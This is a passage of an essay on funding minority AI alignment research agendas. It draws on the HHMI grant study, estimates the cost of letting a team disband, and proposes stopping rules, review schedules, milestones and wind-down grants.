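If an agenda needs years to show results, yearly renewals may push its researchers towards safer questions. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether the terms of a grant change what scientists do. It compared 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical charity, appointed as investigators from 1993 to 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI appointed people for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time and let them change direction. If it didn't renew an appointment, it reduced the money over two years. The NIH had shorter review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance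 of failure at renewal.

The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI ones, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also moved into newer lines of research.

HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops than the comparison group. The study defines a flop as a paper that, after adjusting for its year, attracts fewer citations than the least-cited paper the scientist had published before the appointment. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, we would expect fewer flops, so the increase suggests that the scientists took greater risks. Greater risk is usually worthwhile for a funder who needs only one success.

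Funders have reasons not to rely on the size of the effect. The blog Nintil calls it huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite. Azoulay has said it is unclear how far the model can scale. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer term. HHMI chose investigators who already had strong records, while many people who work on minority agendas have no record that an outsider could check.

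The study therefore supports long terms for researchers whose ability a funder has good reason to trust. Giving an unproven team a one-year grant before a five-year one would limit the loss if the funder has misjudged its members.

### What disappears when a team disbands

Stopping does less harm if someone can restart the agenda later. Viola reasons that a scientific community works more efficiently when its members switch methods less often, because switching takes time and money. A funder that ends an agenda and revives it ten years later pays for the same training twice. Professors committed to one approach also seldom hire candidates from its rival, so an agenda that loses its last university post may not get another.

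Papers usually omit failed approaches, why a definition has its present form, and judgement about which problems are tractable, so new researchers may spend their first years repeating old mistakes.

If, as assumed earlier, a senior researcher can train two people at once and training takes two years, three remaining researchers could become a group of nine in two years. If everyone has left, three newcomers must first teach themselves from the papers. If that takes three years, the agenda reaches nine people after five years instead of two.

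Keeping the three researchers costs £330,000 a year at the £110,000 per researcher assumed earlier. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the leading approach fails and people need the alternative, and a 10% chance that the alternative would then work. These figures are invented. The expense is worthwhile if having a solution three years sooner is worth more than £66 million:

£330,000 / (0.05 × 0.10) = £66 million

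That is a low threshold if the problem is as serious as many alignment researchers think. But other agendas will also meet it, and they compete for the same money. The threshold is higher when outsiders keep the relevant skills alive, as electrochemists did after most scientists abandoned cold fusion. A group that only preserves old results for a decade will probably lose its best people.

A minority may need only a few people. When physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift through the 1920s and 1930s. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the arguments against them were good at the time.

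### A rule for stopping

A funder can set most of the conditions for stopping before the first payment, while it is still on good terms with the team and has no sunk costs. The example here is a five-year grant of £1.65 million to a three-person team.

The grant should end after five years unless someone makes a new case for it. If the funder must instead justify stopping, a weak agenda can keep its funding because nobody wants to argue for closing it. The funder should also write down why it chose five years. A team waiting for better proof-checking tools, for example, should get a term that matches when it expects to have them.

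The team should draft its own milestones, because outsiders rarely know which steps matter. An experimental team might predict the result of a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. A theory team might commit to proving or refuting a named conjecture, or to showing that the question was badly posed. Each list should include at least one result that would lead the team to recommend stopping.

Outside reviewers then check progress. The frequency of the reviews matters, because even a sound agenda will sometimes have a bad year. Suppose that a sound agenda has a 20% chance of failing any review and an unsound one has a 70% chance:

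| Rule | Sound agenda passes all five years | Unsound agenda passes all five years | Average years paid to an unsound agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review, stop at the first failure | 33% | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| Yearly review, stop after two failures in a row | 87% | 14% | 3.1 |
| One review at the end | 80% | 30% | 5 |

Stopping at the first failure saves the most money, but it would end two thirds of the sound agendas. Stopping after two failures in a row keeps more sound agendas and closes more unsound ones than a single final review does. This assumes that each review is independent, so the funder should change at least some of the reviewers each year. The yearly review should also be short, perhaps a few pages and a conversation, or the team will start choosing work that looks good every twelve months.

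The reviewers should include someone who uses the agenda's results and someone who works on the leading approach. They should judge whether the agenda has become more or less likely to work if the leading approach fails. A team can make good progress while its agenda loses value as a hedge, for example because a larger agenda has adopted the team's best idea.

When the funding ends, a final grant of about a year lets the researchers finish papers, look for jobs and apply elsewhere. For three people that costs £330,000, a fifth of the original grant. The funder should set this money aside at the start, since it may be reluctant to spend it after losing faith in the agenda. By contrast, MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in the same month their departure was announced.

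Funders should make the last payment conditional on a written record, published where other researchers will find it. The record should cover what the team tried, what failed and why, and which questions remain open. It should also name the people who could teach the subject and the developments that would justify restarting the work. For example, if an agenda ended because it was too slow, credible evidence that powerful AI will arrive later than expected would justify restarting it.

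### How the rule can go wrong

A funder can keep renewing a team's grant indefinitely, even if each grant has an end date. A cost of £330,000 a year looks small beside a large funder's budget, the grantmaker knows the researchers personally, and closing the team would mean admitting that the earlier grants achieved little. After three five-year terms, the funder has spent £4.95 million, which could have supported three agendas for five years each, and the researchers have become harder to employ elsewhere.

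A funder can make this less likely by giving the renewal decision to someone who didn't approve the original grant. It could also require another funder to pay half of a third term. A strict limit of two terms would be simpler, but it could end an agenda that needs as long to succeed as neural networks did, unless universities or other donors take over. Any fixed limit has this problem, which Lakatos's critics also raised about degenerating research programmes.

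Funders also end agendas for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a new director, a fall in the donor's wealth or a change of strategy. Paying all five years of funding upfront into an account controlled by the host institution protects the team from these changes. It also makes it harder for the funder to stop after two failed reviews, so the contract has to specify who can release or return the money.

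Teams may also choose milestones they are sure to reach. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of being sound, and that the team would meet an easy milestone 95% of the time if the agenda is sound and 90% of the time if it isn't. Meeting it raises the chance that the agenda is sound only to 21%. If the team would meet a harder milestone 40% of the time with a sound agenda and only 5% of the time with an unsound one, meeting it raises the chance to 67%, while missing it lowers the chance to 14%.

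Funders can detect easy milestones by asking a few outsiders, before the work begins, how likely the team is to meet each one. If they all say 95%, the funder will learn almost nothing from the result. Researchers whose salaries depend on the outcome have good reason to resist harder milestones, and ambitious teams will often miss them. Under the rule of two failures in a row, a funder can promise that one missed milestone won't end the grant. It can also ask reviewers to count a miss as a pass if the team explains it promptly and has learned something others can use.
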